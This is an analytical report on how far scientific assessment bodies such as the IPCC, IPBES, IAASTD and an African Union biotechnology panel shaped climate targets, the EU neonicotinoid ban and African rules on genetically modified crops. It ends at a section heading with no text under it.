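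Governments set up the Structured Expert Dialogue for this review in 2012. Between 2013 and 2015, negotiators questioned scientists directly, including some who had written the IPCC's fifth report. The dialogue's final report advised governments to treat 2°C as a line to defend rather than a safe level of warming, and to prefer less warming. It acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust. The IPCC's fifth report had found only a handful of studies on how to limit warming to that level.

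The Paris Agreement of December 2015 commits governments to holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Keating (2026), in the Carbon Brief briefing *Q&A*, notes that the IPCC's fifth report has received credit for informing this goal. The timing is consistent with that, and the conference's decision on the review took note of the dialogue. But bargaining explains the wording about as well. The islands had campaigned for 1.5°C for seven years and had the support of more than a hundred developing countries, and "pursue efforts" gave them the number without binding anyone to reach it. I think it would be too generous to credit the scientists with the number itself, but they did change the status of 2°C from a safe level to an upper limit.

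The Paris conference then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, so the initiative again came from politicians. The report, published in October 2018, found that keeping to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require the world's net carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and to reach zero around 2050. For 2°C, the date was around 2070. The Paris Agreement had only mentioned balancing emissions and removals some time in the second half of the century. Governments and campaigners now had a date, which was earlier than most had planned for. At the climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

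Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 required an 80% cut in greenhouse gases by 2050, compared with 1990. After the special report came out, the government asked its statutory adviser, the Committee on Climate Change, whether to go further. In May 2019 the committee drew on the report to recommend net zero by 2050, and parliament changed the 80% to 100% in June.

The first two tests of cause are easy to pass here. The third is harder, since an energy minister had told parliament in March 2016 that Britain would put the Paris goal of net zero into law. The committee had also concluded that net zero would now cost about as much as parliament had expected to pay for an 80% cut, largely because technology had become cheaper. School strikes and street protests were in the news that spring, and a prime minister about to leave office wanted a legacy. The special report probably explains why the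 target was set for 2050 and adopted in 2019. But a net-zero law of some kind looked likely anyway, and Sweden had passed one in 2017, before the report was published.

The special report's influence is even clearer in New Zealand's law of November 2019, which requires a cut of 24–47% in methane from livestock and waste by 2050. Legislators took that range from the report's scenarios for farming. Six years later, in October 2025, the government announced that it would lower the range to 14–24%, so basing a legal target on a scientific assessment does not ensure that it will last.

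None of these laws specifies a technology. National advisers and ministries had to work out what net zero meant for cars, boilers and power stations. Britain's committee advised ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035 at the latest, when the official plan was 2040. Ministers moved the date to 2030, then back to 2035, then to 2030 again. Party politics and the car industry explain these changes better than anything the IPCC had published. The IPCC's influence is strong on the overall target and weakens as decisions get closer to specific technologies.

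Carbon removal is a partial exception. Pearce and Mahony point out that many scenarios for staying within the temperature limits depended on technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air that essentially did not exist when they wrote. The scenarios added these technologies to the options governments discuss, which is level two. The IPCC also plans a 2027 methodology report on carbon removal and carbon capture, which would give governments a common way to count the results. That matters to anyone who wants to subsidise such plants, but the report comes from the IPCC's task force on emission inventories and is unrelated to the regional chapters.

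The islands' own chapter played a supporting part at most. It described what they stood to lose, but the scenarios behind the 2050 date are global. *Expert Advice and Global Environmental Governance* reports that small islands and the poorest countries had also long pressed the subject of "loss and damage", the harm from climate change that people cannot adapt to, before the sixth report assessed it. One of the 18 IPCC experts interviewed for that study thought the science had then made the idea politically viable despite some politicians' discomfort. Regional demand can evidently change what a global panel studies, and that may matter as much as a region's own chapter.

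At the fourth level, the world is not meeting the temperature goal. KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* reports that the UN projected in October 2026 that the world would warm by another 2.2°F (about 1.2°C) this century. Compagnon and Cramer put warming at roughly 1°C a decade ago, so the total would exceed 2°C.

### Africa's thin research base

The quality of a regional chapter is limited by the research available to review. The Africa chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report found that research on Africa received 3.8% of the world's climate research funding between 1990 and 2019. Institutions in Europe and North America received 78% of the funding for research on Africa, while African institutions received 14.5%. Many African countries also lack weather stations that report regularly, which makes the projections most needed for adaptation plans less reliable.

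Recruiting more African authors helps only partly, because they still have to assess a literature that foreign teams largely wrote and whose questions those teams largely chose. *Expert Advice and Global Environmental Governance* reports that about 35% of the experts on the IPCC's sixth report came from the Global South. After the fourth report gave a wrong date for the melting of Himalayan glaciers, the panel tightened its rules on material without peer review. Pearce and Mahony argue that this protects credibility but may also exclude what ministries and aid agencies know about places where few scientists work.

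### The dispute over the next reports

The seventh round of reports began in 2023, and governments still have not agreed when the working groups should deliver. They are arguing over the "global stocktake", a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement that informs the next national pledges. The second one ends at a climate summit in late 2028. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many rich countries, the small islands and the least developed countries want all three reports by then, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the timetables on the table, including these four:

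| Proposal | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | February 2028 | March 2028 | April 2028 |
| IPCC co-chairs | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| A middle option from the October 2026 talks | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Based on Saudi and Indian submissions | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

The publication date of the physical science volume hardly changes between the timetables. The volume with the regional chapters could come out anywhere between March 2028 and April 2029, and under the timetable with the latest date, the global stocktake would finish without it.

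India says it wants scientists from developing countries to be able to take part properly, and Kenya makes a similar case about representation. Saudi Arabia argues that small government teams cannot review three reports in quick succession. These arguments concern legitimacy, while the islands' argument concerns salience, because a report on impacts is less useful to them after the bargaining is over. Saudi Arabia and Russia, as big oil exporters, may also prefer to keep a new mitigation report out of the 2028 talks, though that would not explain Kenya's position. Governments have spent six meetings arguing over the dates, which they would hardly have done if they thought the reports made no difference.

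The sixth of these meetings, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, ended without a timetable or a budget. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said the reports could appear in time only if governments agreed on dates before the end of 2026. Governments met again online from 1 December and approved a partial budget for 2027, but postponed the timetable decision to a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that poor connections and power cuts would make it difficult for them to meet online. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the outcome, a negotiator from Chad says that fewer than ten managed to take part.

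### The US withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to leave 66 international bodies. The memorandum, reprinted in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC and IPBES. It also lists the UN's economic commissions for Africa, for Latin America and the Caribbean, and for Asia and the Pacific, which a regional panel might otherwise ask for support.

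The IPCC is open to every UN member and has no formal procedure for leaving. A government withdraws by no longer attending, as the United States began to do in 2025, when it missed a plenary for the first time since 1988. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal still counts 55 authors from US institutions on the seventh report. They were nominated through other channels, and universities and foundations are raising money for their travel. US researchers therefore still contribute to the chapters, but the US government gives up its say over the wording of the summaries.

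US funding is harder to replace. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history but gave nothing in 2025. E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* reports that it paid around $1.8 million in 2024, while Germany, the next largest donor, paid $383,000. Other countries filled the gap when the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017. The immediate cause of the threatened shutdown at the end of 2026, however, was the governments' dispute over dates. They had tied the budget to that dispute, and without an agreed budget the secretariat may not spend even the money it has.

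A future US government could return as easily as this one left. *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that Democratic members of Congress told the November 2026 climate summit they hoped to rebuild the country's credibility, but they cannot reverse the president's order themselves.

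## IPBES assessments, pollinators and pesticides

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) reviews research on species and ecosystems, much as the IPCC does for climate. Ecosystem services are the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water or the pollination of crops. Ninety-four governments founded IPBES in 2012, and by May 2019 it had 132 members, according to Bridgewater, Loyau and Schmeller (2019). The United States has since announced that it is leaving both IPBES and the IPCC. IPBES is an independent body, not a UN agency, although the UN Environment Programme hosts its secretariat.

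Some IPBES assessments cover one theme worldwide, such as pollinators or degraded land, and others cover all of nature in one region. IPBES also published a report on scenario methods in 2016 and a global assessment in 2019. Regional assessments ought to suit IPBES better than the IPCC, because a wetland disappears in one place and often for local reasons, while a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. *The 2019 review of IPBES and future priorities* (Stevance, Bridgewater and colleagues, 2019) notes that the platform's backers accepted this point and planned regional assessments from the start.

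An IPBES assessment takes two to three years and proceeds from an agreed outline to line-by-line approval of the summary. *Expertise for policy-relevant knowledge* (2023) describes how responsibility passes back and forth between governments and scientists. Governments propose topics, a 25-member expert panel and a 10-person bureau rank them, and the plenary of member governments decides which to pursue. The pollinator assessment of 2016 and the four regional assessments of 2018 followed this procedure, so the procedure can't explain why one had more influence than the others.

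### The pollinator assessment

IPBES began its assessment of pollinators, pollination and food production in 2014. The assessment involved 74 experts, and some scientists objected that two of them worked for Syngenta and Bayer, which sell insecticides that may harm bees. It drew on about 3,000 scientific publications, according to IPBES (2016), and governments approved the summary in Kuala Lumpur in February 2016. The assessment found that pollinators are declining because of human activities and climate change, according to a summary by IISD, a think tank that follows environmental negotiations. It covered pesticides at length but did not recommend banning any, since IPBES is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. IDDRI, a French policy institute, praised its coverage of the natural sciences but wanted more study of policies.

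When the report came out, the Convention on Biological Diversity, the UN's main biodiversity treaty, already had a process for considering IPBES's work and had run an international pollinator initiative since the early 2000s. The convention's scientific advisers received the summary in April 2016. That December, in Cancún, its member governments adopted decision XIII/15, which names the assessment in its title and encourages governments to use the report "as appropriate" to guide their efforts on pollinators. They followed it in 2018 with a plan of action on pollinators for 2018–2030.

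The decision passes all three tests of cause, because it came after the assessment, openly draws on it and would almost certainly not have taken this form without it. Sir Robert Watson, who chaired IPBES at the time, considered it unusual that the convention endorsed the report, because it normally only "welcomes" reports. But the decision does not oblige any government to allow, ban or restrict anything. It counts as a formal decision, at level three, although it only encourages other decisions.

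The Netherlands also launched the Coalition of the Willing on Pollinators in Cancún with 11 other governments. IEEP's *Pollinator initiatives in EU Member States* (2017) reports that ten of the signatories were EU members. The signatories promised to write national strategies consistent with the IPBES assessment. The coalition later grew to 30 countries, and its secretary has said it would not exist without the IPBES assessment.

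### Which national strategies came from it?

The University of Reading's *Driving a step change in international policy to protect pollinators* makes the fullest case for the assessment's influence. Simon Potts, a Reading professor, co-chaired the assessment, and the university submitted this account to the national exercise that helps set British universities' research funding. The account lists 13 established pollinator strategies, from Brazil to Norway, and attributes all of them at least in part to the assessment and the Cancún decision.

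Wales published its pollinator plan in 2013, England in 2014 and Ireland in 2015, all before the IPBES assessment, so the assessment can only have influenced how these governments later revised or carried out their plans. The United States also finished its plan before the assessment came out, according to IPBES's *Report on the review of the Platform* (2019), which an outside panel wrote. Switzerland had already completed a national study, which the assessment reinforced. The Dutch strategy of 2018 is more likely to owe something to the assessment, since the Netherlands had by then founded a coalition around the assessment's report.

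The IPBES pollinator assessment probably also influenced the EU Pollinators Initiative of June 2018, which set up monitoring of pollinators and called for revised national plans to reduce the risks of pesticides. The Commission official in charge of the initiative said that no other global review carried the same weight as the assessment. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)395* (2018) notes that the biodiversity convention had endorsed the findings. IPBES (2018) says only that the assessment "partly informed" the initiative.

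Most of these strategies deal with habitats, monitoring and public awareness. Brazil came closer to a technology policy outcome in 2017, when it adopted procedures for assessing the risks of pesticides to pollinators. IPBES's *Impact Tracking Page* describes the procedures as partly based on the assessment, but IPBES keeps this database mainly for communications and public relations and does not independently verify the entries. Since 2012, Brazil's environment agency had also been re-examining insecticides that may harm bees, which is an obvious alternative explanation for the procedures.

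### The European ban on neonicotinoids

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that plants absorb and carry through their tissues. Farmers often coat seeds with them, which protects the young plants from insects but also leaves traces in their nectar and pollen. In May 2018, two years after the IPBES pollinator assessment, the EU banned all outdoor use of clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, then the three best-known neonicotinoids. The timing could suggest that IPBES influenced the ban, which is the kind of decision a panel must influence to change technology policy.

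The legal record shows that the EU's regulatory process was already under way before the IPBES assessment. Under EU law, the Commission can restrict an approved pesticide if new evidence suggests it no longer meets the conditions for approval. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses that evidence.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Spring 2012 | New studies report harm to bees from doses too small to kill them, and the Commission asks EFSA to review the evidence |
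| January 2013 | EFSA finds high risks to bees from some uses |
| May 2013 | The Commission bans many uses on cereals and crops that attract bees |
| February 2015 | The Commission asks EFSA to collect new data |
| November 2015 | The Commission asks EFSA for an updated risk assessment |
| **February 2016** | **Governments approve the IPBES pollinator assessment** |
| October 2016 | EFSA reports high risks after examining additional data from manufacturers |
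| 2017 | The Commission drafts a law confining imidacloprid to permanent greenhouses |
| February 2018 | EFSA completes the updated risk assessment |
| May 2018 | The Commission bans all outdoor use of the three substances |

The 2013 ban was partial because it was based on how bees come into contact with the chemicals. EFSA had identified three main routes: dust that drifts from the field during sowing, residues in nectar and pollen, and droplets that maize plants exude. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 485/2013* (2013) therefore left some uses legal, including on winter cereals, in greenhouses and on crops harvested before they flower. It required manufacturers to supply the missing data by the end of 2014 and committed the European Commission to start reviewing new evidence within two years. That commitment, made three years before IPBES reported, led to the reassessment.

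The later findings undermined the exemptions. EFSA found that clothianidin put bees at risk through the next crops grown on the same land, whichever crop had been treated. Even if a sugar beet field does not attract bees, flowers that grow there the following year may. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/784* (2018) went further by limiting clothianidin to permanent greenhouses, where the plants have to remain for their whole lives. The stated reasons were that the manufacturers had not provided all the information required in 2013 and that the Commission could not rule out further risks to bees without new restrictions.

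IPBES fails the second test because the regulation cites EFSA throughout and never mentions the pollinator assessment. Unlike many laws, this one lists its scientific sources in footnotes, so the omission is evidence against IPBES's influence. The third test also counts against IPBES, because EFSA's work explains both the ban and its timing. Even the University of Reading does not credit its professor with the ban, though it had good reason to, and the outside reviewers of IPBES attribute the ban to EFSA.

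The IPBES assessment may still have influenced the vote indirectly. In 2013 the member states failed to reach an opinion for or against the restrictions, even on appeal, and the Commission adopted them anyway. In 2018 the responsible committee of member states backed the full ban. Some governments must have changed their minds, but the assessment is only one of several possible reasons. Greens/EFA's *EU member states back plans to protect pollinators* says that governments postponed a vote expected in May 2017 because they wanted to see EFSA's conclusions. According to Nature's *EU expected to vote on pesticide ban after major scientific review* (2018), EFSA had surveyed more than 1,500 studies. UKCEH's *Informing practice to protect pollinators* (2021) claims that some of the credit belongs to a British research institute's field trials in several countries, which found that the insecticides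 harmed both honeybees and wild bees.

The European Academies' Science Advisory Council, which brings together national science academies, had also examined the subject before IPBES did, publishing a report on neonicotinoids in April 2015. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Neonicotinoids and their substitutes in sustainable pest control* (2023) says that report prompted similar reviews in other regions, beginning with Africa. The Commission had to deal with EFSA's conclusions, but it did not have to read the academies' report or the IPBES assessment.

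The ban was incomplete at level four. Several governments kept granting emergency permits, especially for sugar beet, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that they could not grant them for treated seeds the EU had expressly banned.

### Four regional assessments

In March 2018, governments meeting in Medellín approved four IPBES assessments, covering Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and Europe and Central Asia. Together they cover the planet except the poles and the open oceans. More than 550 experts from over 100 countries worked on them for three years, according to the Ecosystem Services Partnership.

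The outline for these reports called for authors to examine the effects of policies but, for most regions, did not specify which ones. The outside reviewers found the resulting summaries particularly short of recommendations a government could act on. To illustrate the problem, they tried to turn the main messages on the Americas into steps for a national ministry. A reviewer wrote "I honestly have no idea what this says" beside a message about policies that take account of links between distant places, then suggested trade agreements that protect biodiversity.

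Decisions clearly based on one of the four reports are hard to find. IPBES's review mentions awareness-raising events in Cameroon, South Africa and Japan, and its database lists the creation of a Brazilian platform on biodiversity and ecosystem services as a result of the Americas assessment. But Brazilian researchers had started work on that platform before governments approved the assessment. The platform is also a network of researchers, so its creation was not a decision about technology, though it may later influence one.

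Regional assessments are more likely to have influence through national ones, since a country can apply a regional report's methods at a scale its own ministries can use, but they did not start this work in Viet Nam, Cameroon, Colombia or Ethiopia. Those four countries began receiving international support for national assessments in 2016, two years before the regional reports. Viet Nam launched its first national ecosystem assessment in February 2022, and IPBES's *Impact Tracking Page* links it to IPBES's methods and the global assessment but does not mention the one for Asia and the Pacific. IPBES evidently helped such countries build expertise, though not initially through its regional assessments.

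The largest decision of the following years was the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which the convention's members adopted in December 2022. Among other targets, it asks governments to halve the overall risk from pesticides and highly hazardous chemicals by 2030. The framework's introduction quotes the 2019 IPBES global assessment on the state of nature. That assessment could draw on the regional ones, so regional findings may have reached negotiators through it. Maas, Montana and colleagues had this path in mind when they described regional reports as inputs to a global synthesis. Such an indirect path makes any separate regional influence very difficult to identify, and a quotation about the decline of nature does not explain why negotiators chose a particular target for pesticides.

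### The 2019 external review

IPBES asked for an outside review while it was completing its first programme of work. A ten-member panel, coordinated by the International Science Council, conducted 60 interviews, held group discussions, and commissioned studies of media coverage and academic citations. The panel also received 360 replies to an online survey that the secretariat had sent to more than 14,000 contacts. Fewer than 3% of the contacts answered, and those who did were probably more interested in IPBES than most officials are.

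The panel examined whether IPBES was set up to influence policy, but did not measure that influence because its terms of reference treated doing so as too early. Of the platform's four functions (assessing knowledge, encouraging new research, supporting policy and building capacity), it found policy support the least successful. That support consisted mainly of an online catalogue of policy tools, which governments apparently did not use much. About 80% of survey respondents thought IPBES was meeting its overall objective, but only 59% of those from governments thought it met their need for policy-relevant knowledge.

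The reviewers thought IPBES treated a published assessment as the end of its work and assumed that knowledge would automatically have influence. Natural scientists dominated the groups that planned the reports, and few people who manage land or write policy took part. The reviewers wanted officials and practitioners involved from the first outline, and more analysis of which existing policies work. Stevance and colleagues, who include the review panel's members, acknowledge that involving them must not weaken scientific independence.

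In May 2019, IPBES members adopted a programme up to 2030 that incorporated the review's findings "in part", according to Stevance and colleagues. New topics included the links between biodiversity, water, food and health, and how businesses depend on nature. The reviewers had also called the platform's tracking of its own impact unsystematic and suggested classifying impacts by type. The public database now does so, but it still relies on unverified reports. IPBES (2025) announced the business report as its first fast-track assessment, which might help with the complaint that reports arrive after governments have decided. However, the pollinator assessment took only two years and was still too late for the American plan.

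### Why did the pollinator report travel further?

One explanation is that the pollinator report had a narrower subject. Someone drafting a farm policy can do more with a report on bees and other pollinators than with a survey of all the ecosystems in Africa. The reviewers found that most IPBES assessments covered larger areas than biodiversity managers work with, and named the pollinator report as the exception. After it was published, some of its lead authors wrote a short article in Science proposing ten policies, including stricter standards for approving pesticides. Some people the reviewers consulted found this article much more useful than the report's official summary.

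The comparison is unfair to the regional reports, though. The review's survey ran in September and October 2018, when the pollinator report had been out for two and a half years and the regional ones for about six months. The pollinator report was also the first assessment IPBES released, which gave it extra publicity. IPBES takes up topics that governments request, and Britain, Ireland, Switzerland and the United States were already working on pollinators. The report may therefore have had wide influence because governments were interested in the subject, whatever the report's scope.

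Two other IPBES assessments complicate the explanation further:

| Assessment | Scope | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Pollinators (2016) | One group of animals, worldwide | A convention decision, a coalition of governments and some national strategies |
| Land degradation (2018) | One problem, worldwide | Mainly awareness-raising at the time of the review |
| Four regional reports (2018) | All of nature in each region | Awareness-raising and a possible contribution to the global assessment |
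| Global (2019) | All of nature, worldwide | A charter by G7 environment ministers, Britain's green finance strategy and the 2022 framework |

The land degradation report had a fairly narrow subject, but the UN's desertification convention had meanwhile set up its own scientific body to do similar work. The global assessment was the broadest, and governments took it up widely, although mostly in general commitments. A narrow subject therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a report to be taken up. It seems to matter more whether a particular body is ready to use the report, though four cases are too few to be sure. The Convention on Biological Diversity was such a body for the pollinator and global reports. The regional assessments had no obvious equivalent, because no single authority makes environmental policy for Africa or the Americas.

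Scope seems to matter more when the decision concerns a particular technology. EFSA's question was far narrower than the pollinator assessment's, covering three substances, specific uses and one region's approval rules. EFSA's answer also had legal consequences, because the Commission had grounds to end any use that manufacturers could not show was safe for bees.

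## Two assessments of genetically modified crops in Africa

Africa has no equivalent of the European Food Safety Authority to assess genetically modified crops, which are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, often to make them resist insects or weedkillers. Each government decides for itself. Between 2006 and 2009, when many governments were still writing their first rules, they received two large assessments of the technology. A panel of the African Union (AU) urged them to develop it and regulate it at the same time. The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) treated it as one option among many and stressed how much was still uncertain.

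### The African Union's panel

The AU had at first leaned towards caution. In 2003 its foreign ministers urged member states to use the African Model Law on biosafety, according to the African Union's *Decision on the Report of the Interim Chairperson*. The Model Law was stricter than the Cartagena Protocol, the UN treaty on moving living modified organisms across borders, and would have made exporting countries pay for any harm. Kahn, a journalist for the news site SciDev.Net, reported that the summit at that time also led to a proposal for a panel to advise leaders on politically difficult decisions about modified crops.

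The AU Commission and NEPAD, the AU's development programme, set up the panel in June 2005 for 18 months, according to Sendashonga (2007), who served on it. They asked the panel what would happen if African countries did or did not adopt modern biotechnology, which rules those countries should share, and what scientific staff and laboratories they would need. The panel met in four cities, consulted farmers, companies, churches and members of parliament, and put its drafts online for comment.

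The panel had 14 members. Its chairs were Calestous Juma, a Kenyan professor at Harvard who championed new technology, and Ismail Serageldin, the director of the Library of Alexandria. The other members included Cheick Modibo Diarra, the chairman of Microsoft Africa, and Tewolde Egziabher, the head of Ethiopia's environmental agency, who had helped negotiate the Cartagena Protocol and was a well-known critic of multinational companies. Another member, Mpoko Bokanga, ran the African Agricultural Technology Foundation, which helps African farmers get new crop technology, including modified seed. His foundation supported the panel's work, as did the Gates Foundation and Canada's aid agency.

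*Freedom to Innovate* (Juma and Serageldin, 2008) presents the panel's 20 recommendations on biotechnology, which cover medicines, livestock, fish, forests and fuels as well as crops. The panel found no compelling evidence that approved foods made with biotechnology harm the people who eat them. It wanted governments to make field trials easier to approve, judge products case by case and build their own ability to assess risks. The panel called this approach "co-evolution", meaning that a country develops its rules and technology together instead of finishing the rules first. It also proposed 20-year programmes in which each region would specialise, with West Africa taking crops and East Africa livestock. It did not tell any government to approve a particular crop.

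### The international assessment

IAASTD also began with an argument about modified crops. The summary of the sub-Saharan volume of its *Agriculture at a Crossroads* traces the project to discussions at the World Bank with companies and campaign groups about the science of such crops. The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) then consulted more than 800 people in 2003. By the time governments approved the plan in 2004, it covered all the knowledge and technology used in farming, including farmers' own knowledge.

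The organisers combined two earlier models. Governments approved the summaries, as in the IPCC, but held only half of the 60 seats on the body that ran the project. The other half went to campaign groups, farmers' and consumers' organisations, companies and international bodies. About 400 experts wrote a global report and five regional ones. Reviewers complained that the drafts were too negative, and disagreed with one another so much that the authors made the existence of conflicting interpretations one of their main findings. The reports listed options without ranking them and made no recommendations.

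| | African Union panel | IAASTD |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | African Union and NEPAD | World Bank, FAO and five other international bodies |
| Authors | 14 panel members | About 400 experts |
| Subject | Biotechnology in Africa | Agricultural knowledge and technology, worldwide and in five regions |
| Form of advice | 20 recommendations on biotechnology | Unranked options |
| Approval | Science ministers, November 2006 | Governments, April 2008 |

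IAASTD's synthesis report described the evidence on genetically modified crops as often anecdotal and contradictory. Some crops had yielded 10–33% more in some places and less in others. Seed industry representatives walked out in January 2008. According to a Nature editorial, they would not sign a document that gave biotechnology such a low priority. GMWatch, which campaigns against modified crops, reposted the editorial in *Nature on IAASTD and banGMfood* (2008).

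Governments met in Johannesburg that April. IAASTD's *Statement by Governments on Executive Summary* lists 58 that approved the summary of the synthesis and three that did not fully approve it: Australia, Canada and the United States, all large growers of modified crops. Seventeen African governments approved the sub-Saharan summary, including Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, Ethiopia and Zambia. South Africa, the host, and Burkina Faso are missing from both lists. South Africa already grew modified crops commercially and Burkina Faso was about to, but the published lists include no reasons for any absence.

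The two assessments conflicted less than their reputations suggest. The panel's statement about harm concerned people who eat modified food, while IAASTD's doubts about yields concerned farmers who plant it, so a minister could accept both. The sub-Saharan volume of IAASTD's *Agriculture at a Crossroads* (2009) called for safety rules and enforcement to accompany any adoption of biotechnology, and said Africa urgently needed people and equipment to assess the risks. The panel wanted the same. The volume cited the panel's draft in support of a regional approach, and reported criticism that the AU's own Model Law was unworkable and would force countries to re-examine products they already considered safe.

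The two assessments also drew on some of the same institutions. Juma founded the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi, which hosted IAASTD's regional staff.

### Did the African Union adopt "Freedom to Innovate"?

Several accounts credit the AU's heads of state with adopting the panel's report. The official documents do not support them.

Africa's science ministers considered a draft in Cairo in November 2006. According to IISD's *Extraordinary Conference of the African Ministerial Council on Science and Technology* (2006), Serageldin told the experts preparing the meeting that too much attention to risk had shut Africa out of several technological revolutions. At the same session, an AU official presented a separate African Strategy on Biosafety, warned of many risks and defended the Model Law. The ministers endorsed the panel's report and promised to work on a 20-year biotechnology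 strategy, but their recommendations to the heads of state were about other matters, such as research spending and a patent organisation. Sawahel, another SciDev.Net journalist, reported that the ministers would not ask the heads of state to endorse the biotechnology strategy.

In January 2007 the AU's foreign ministers took note of the Cairo meeting's report and endorsed its recommendations (African Union, *Decisions*, 2007). The heads of state then took note of the foreign ministers' recommendations (African Union, *Decision on the Report of the Extraordinary Conference of Ministers*). Neither decision mentions the panel or biotechnology.

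The day after the summit, the SciDev.Net article *AU endorses biotechnology plan, but not science fund* (2007) nevertheless reported that the heads of state had endorsed a 20-year biotechnology plan. By June the plant scientist Jennifer Thomson was writing, in *Taking on biotechnology the African way* (2007), that they had endorsed "Freedom to Innovate" itself. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotechnology, wrote in *The African Biotech Plan* (2008) that African leaders had committed themselves to the panel's recommendations. NEPAD staff still used the word "adopted" a decade later. These writers may have assumed that the foreign ministers, by endorsing the Cairo recommendations, had endorsed everything the science ministers agreed to there.

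Nature's editors were still asking the AU to endorse the report formally in November 2008, more than a year after it had appeared online. They reported that senior officials at the AU Commission were nervous about releasing it, because people expected an AU document to be harsher on multinational companies. The printed edition, which carries the AU's name, ran to 500 copies. Science ministers had endorsed a draft, but the 2007 summit did not adopt the report. The ministers' formal endorsement did not change any national rule on modified crops.

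### The biosafety network and national laws

The African Biosafety Network of Expertise is the institution that best matches the panel's advice. It trains the officials who judge applications to test or grow modified crops. NEPAD founded it in 2008 with Michigan State University and money from the Gates Foundation, according to *Strengthening regulatory capacity for gene drives in Africa* (Glover, Akinbo and colleagues, 2018). Network staff surveyed officials in 18 countries, then concentrated on the countries that would soon have to make decisions and had the political will to make them.

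Before the network was set up, the panel had recommended that NEPAD build up expertise in regulation, and Glover and colleagues, who worked for NEPAD and the network, cite the panel's report as part of the background. But science ministers had already asked NEPAD in 2003 to build capacity for assessing risks and to promote regional biosafety facilities. The Gates Foundation had also helped pay for the panel, so a donor with an interest in crop technology might have financed such a network anyway. The panel probably strengthened the case for the network rather than originating the idea. IAASTD's sub-Saharan volume came out too late to have prompted the network.

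By 2018, 49 AU members had ratified the Cartagena Protocol and 12 had passed biosafety laws. Much of this activity followed from the protocol, which obliges its members to set up procedures for imports. The UN Environment Programme was also helping almost every African country draft a policy before the panel's report came out. South Africa, Malawi and Burkina Faso had passed their laws by 2006, and Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria followed between 2009 and 2015. Glover and colleagues, whose job was to bring science to regulators, think that science is not the best motivator for passing biosafety laws. In their experience, parliaments act when farmers demand better seed, and otherwise the process can take five years or more.

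The panel's hopes for shared regional rules were mostly unmet. West African ministers adopted a biotechnology plan for 2007–2010, but MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reports that the plan followed from a decision at their previous conference. COMESA, the trade bloc for eastern and southern Africa, agreed on a common policy, but according to Glover and colleagues, national laws in some member states made it impossible to implement.

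### What governments decided

Few African countries grew modified crops in these years. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Review report on progress in the implementation of sustainable development commitments* (2015) counted three (Burkina Faso, Egypt and South Africa) and six more running field trials. Decisions in Burkina Faso, Kenya and Nigeria show what moved governments toward or away from modified crops.

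| Country | Before the two assessments | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | Cotton trials from 2003, biosafety law in 2006 | Allowed modified cotton in 2008, dropped it by 2016 |
| Kenya | Field trials under interim rules | Biosafety law in 2009, ban on food imports in 2012, cotton allowed in 2019, ban lifted in 2022 |
| Nigeria | Early work on modified cowpea | Biosafety law in 2015, then approved cotton (2018), cowpea (2019) and maize (2024) |

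Burkina Faso approved cotton carrying a bacterial gene that kills caterpillars in 2008, soon after "Freedom to Innovate" appeared, but the government had begun the trials and passed the law before the panel reported. The American company Monsanto had bred the gene into local varieties. By 2014 farmers were growing the new cotton on most of the country's cotton land, spraying less and generally earning more. But the cotton companies, the largest of them partly state-owned, found that its fibres were shorter than those of the old varieties and sold for less. They returned to conventional seed by 2016 and demanded compensation from Monsanto. Neither assessment was the reason for the approval or the reversal.

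Kenya's government changed its policy more often. Its cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food in November 2012, two months after a French team reported tumours in rats fed modified maize. Food safety agencies rejected the study, and the journal withdrew it in 2013, but the ban remained. In October 2022, during the worst drought in about forty years, a new president's cabinet lifted the ban and allowed farmers to grow modified crops. Opponents went to court, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended the decision until it had heard their case.

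Nigeria comes closest to what the panel recommended. Its regulators allowed trials before there was a law, consistent with the panel's idea of co-evolution, and later approved a modified cowpea that public researchers had bred for local farmers. Cowpea is a staple in West Africa, where the panel wanted work on crops to concentrate. But Nigerian scientists were already looking into insect-resistant cowpea when the panel's report came out. Bokanga's foundation coordinated the project, the US government helped fund it, and Monsanto supplied the gene for free. The same network of people and donors was behind both the panel and the crop, so it is hard to isolate the panel's influence.

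The panel's consensus did little to constrain even its own members. In 2009, while panel member Egziabher ran Ethiopia's environmental agency, the country passed a biosafety law so strict that it deterred research. Parliament relaxed the law in 2015, and the government approved genetically modified cotton in 2018.

### Donors, seed companies, export markets and hunger

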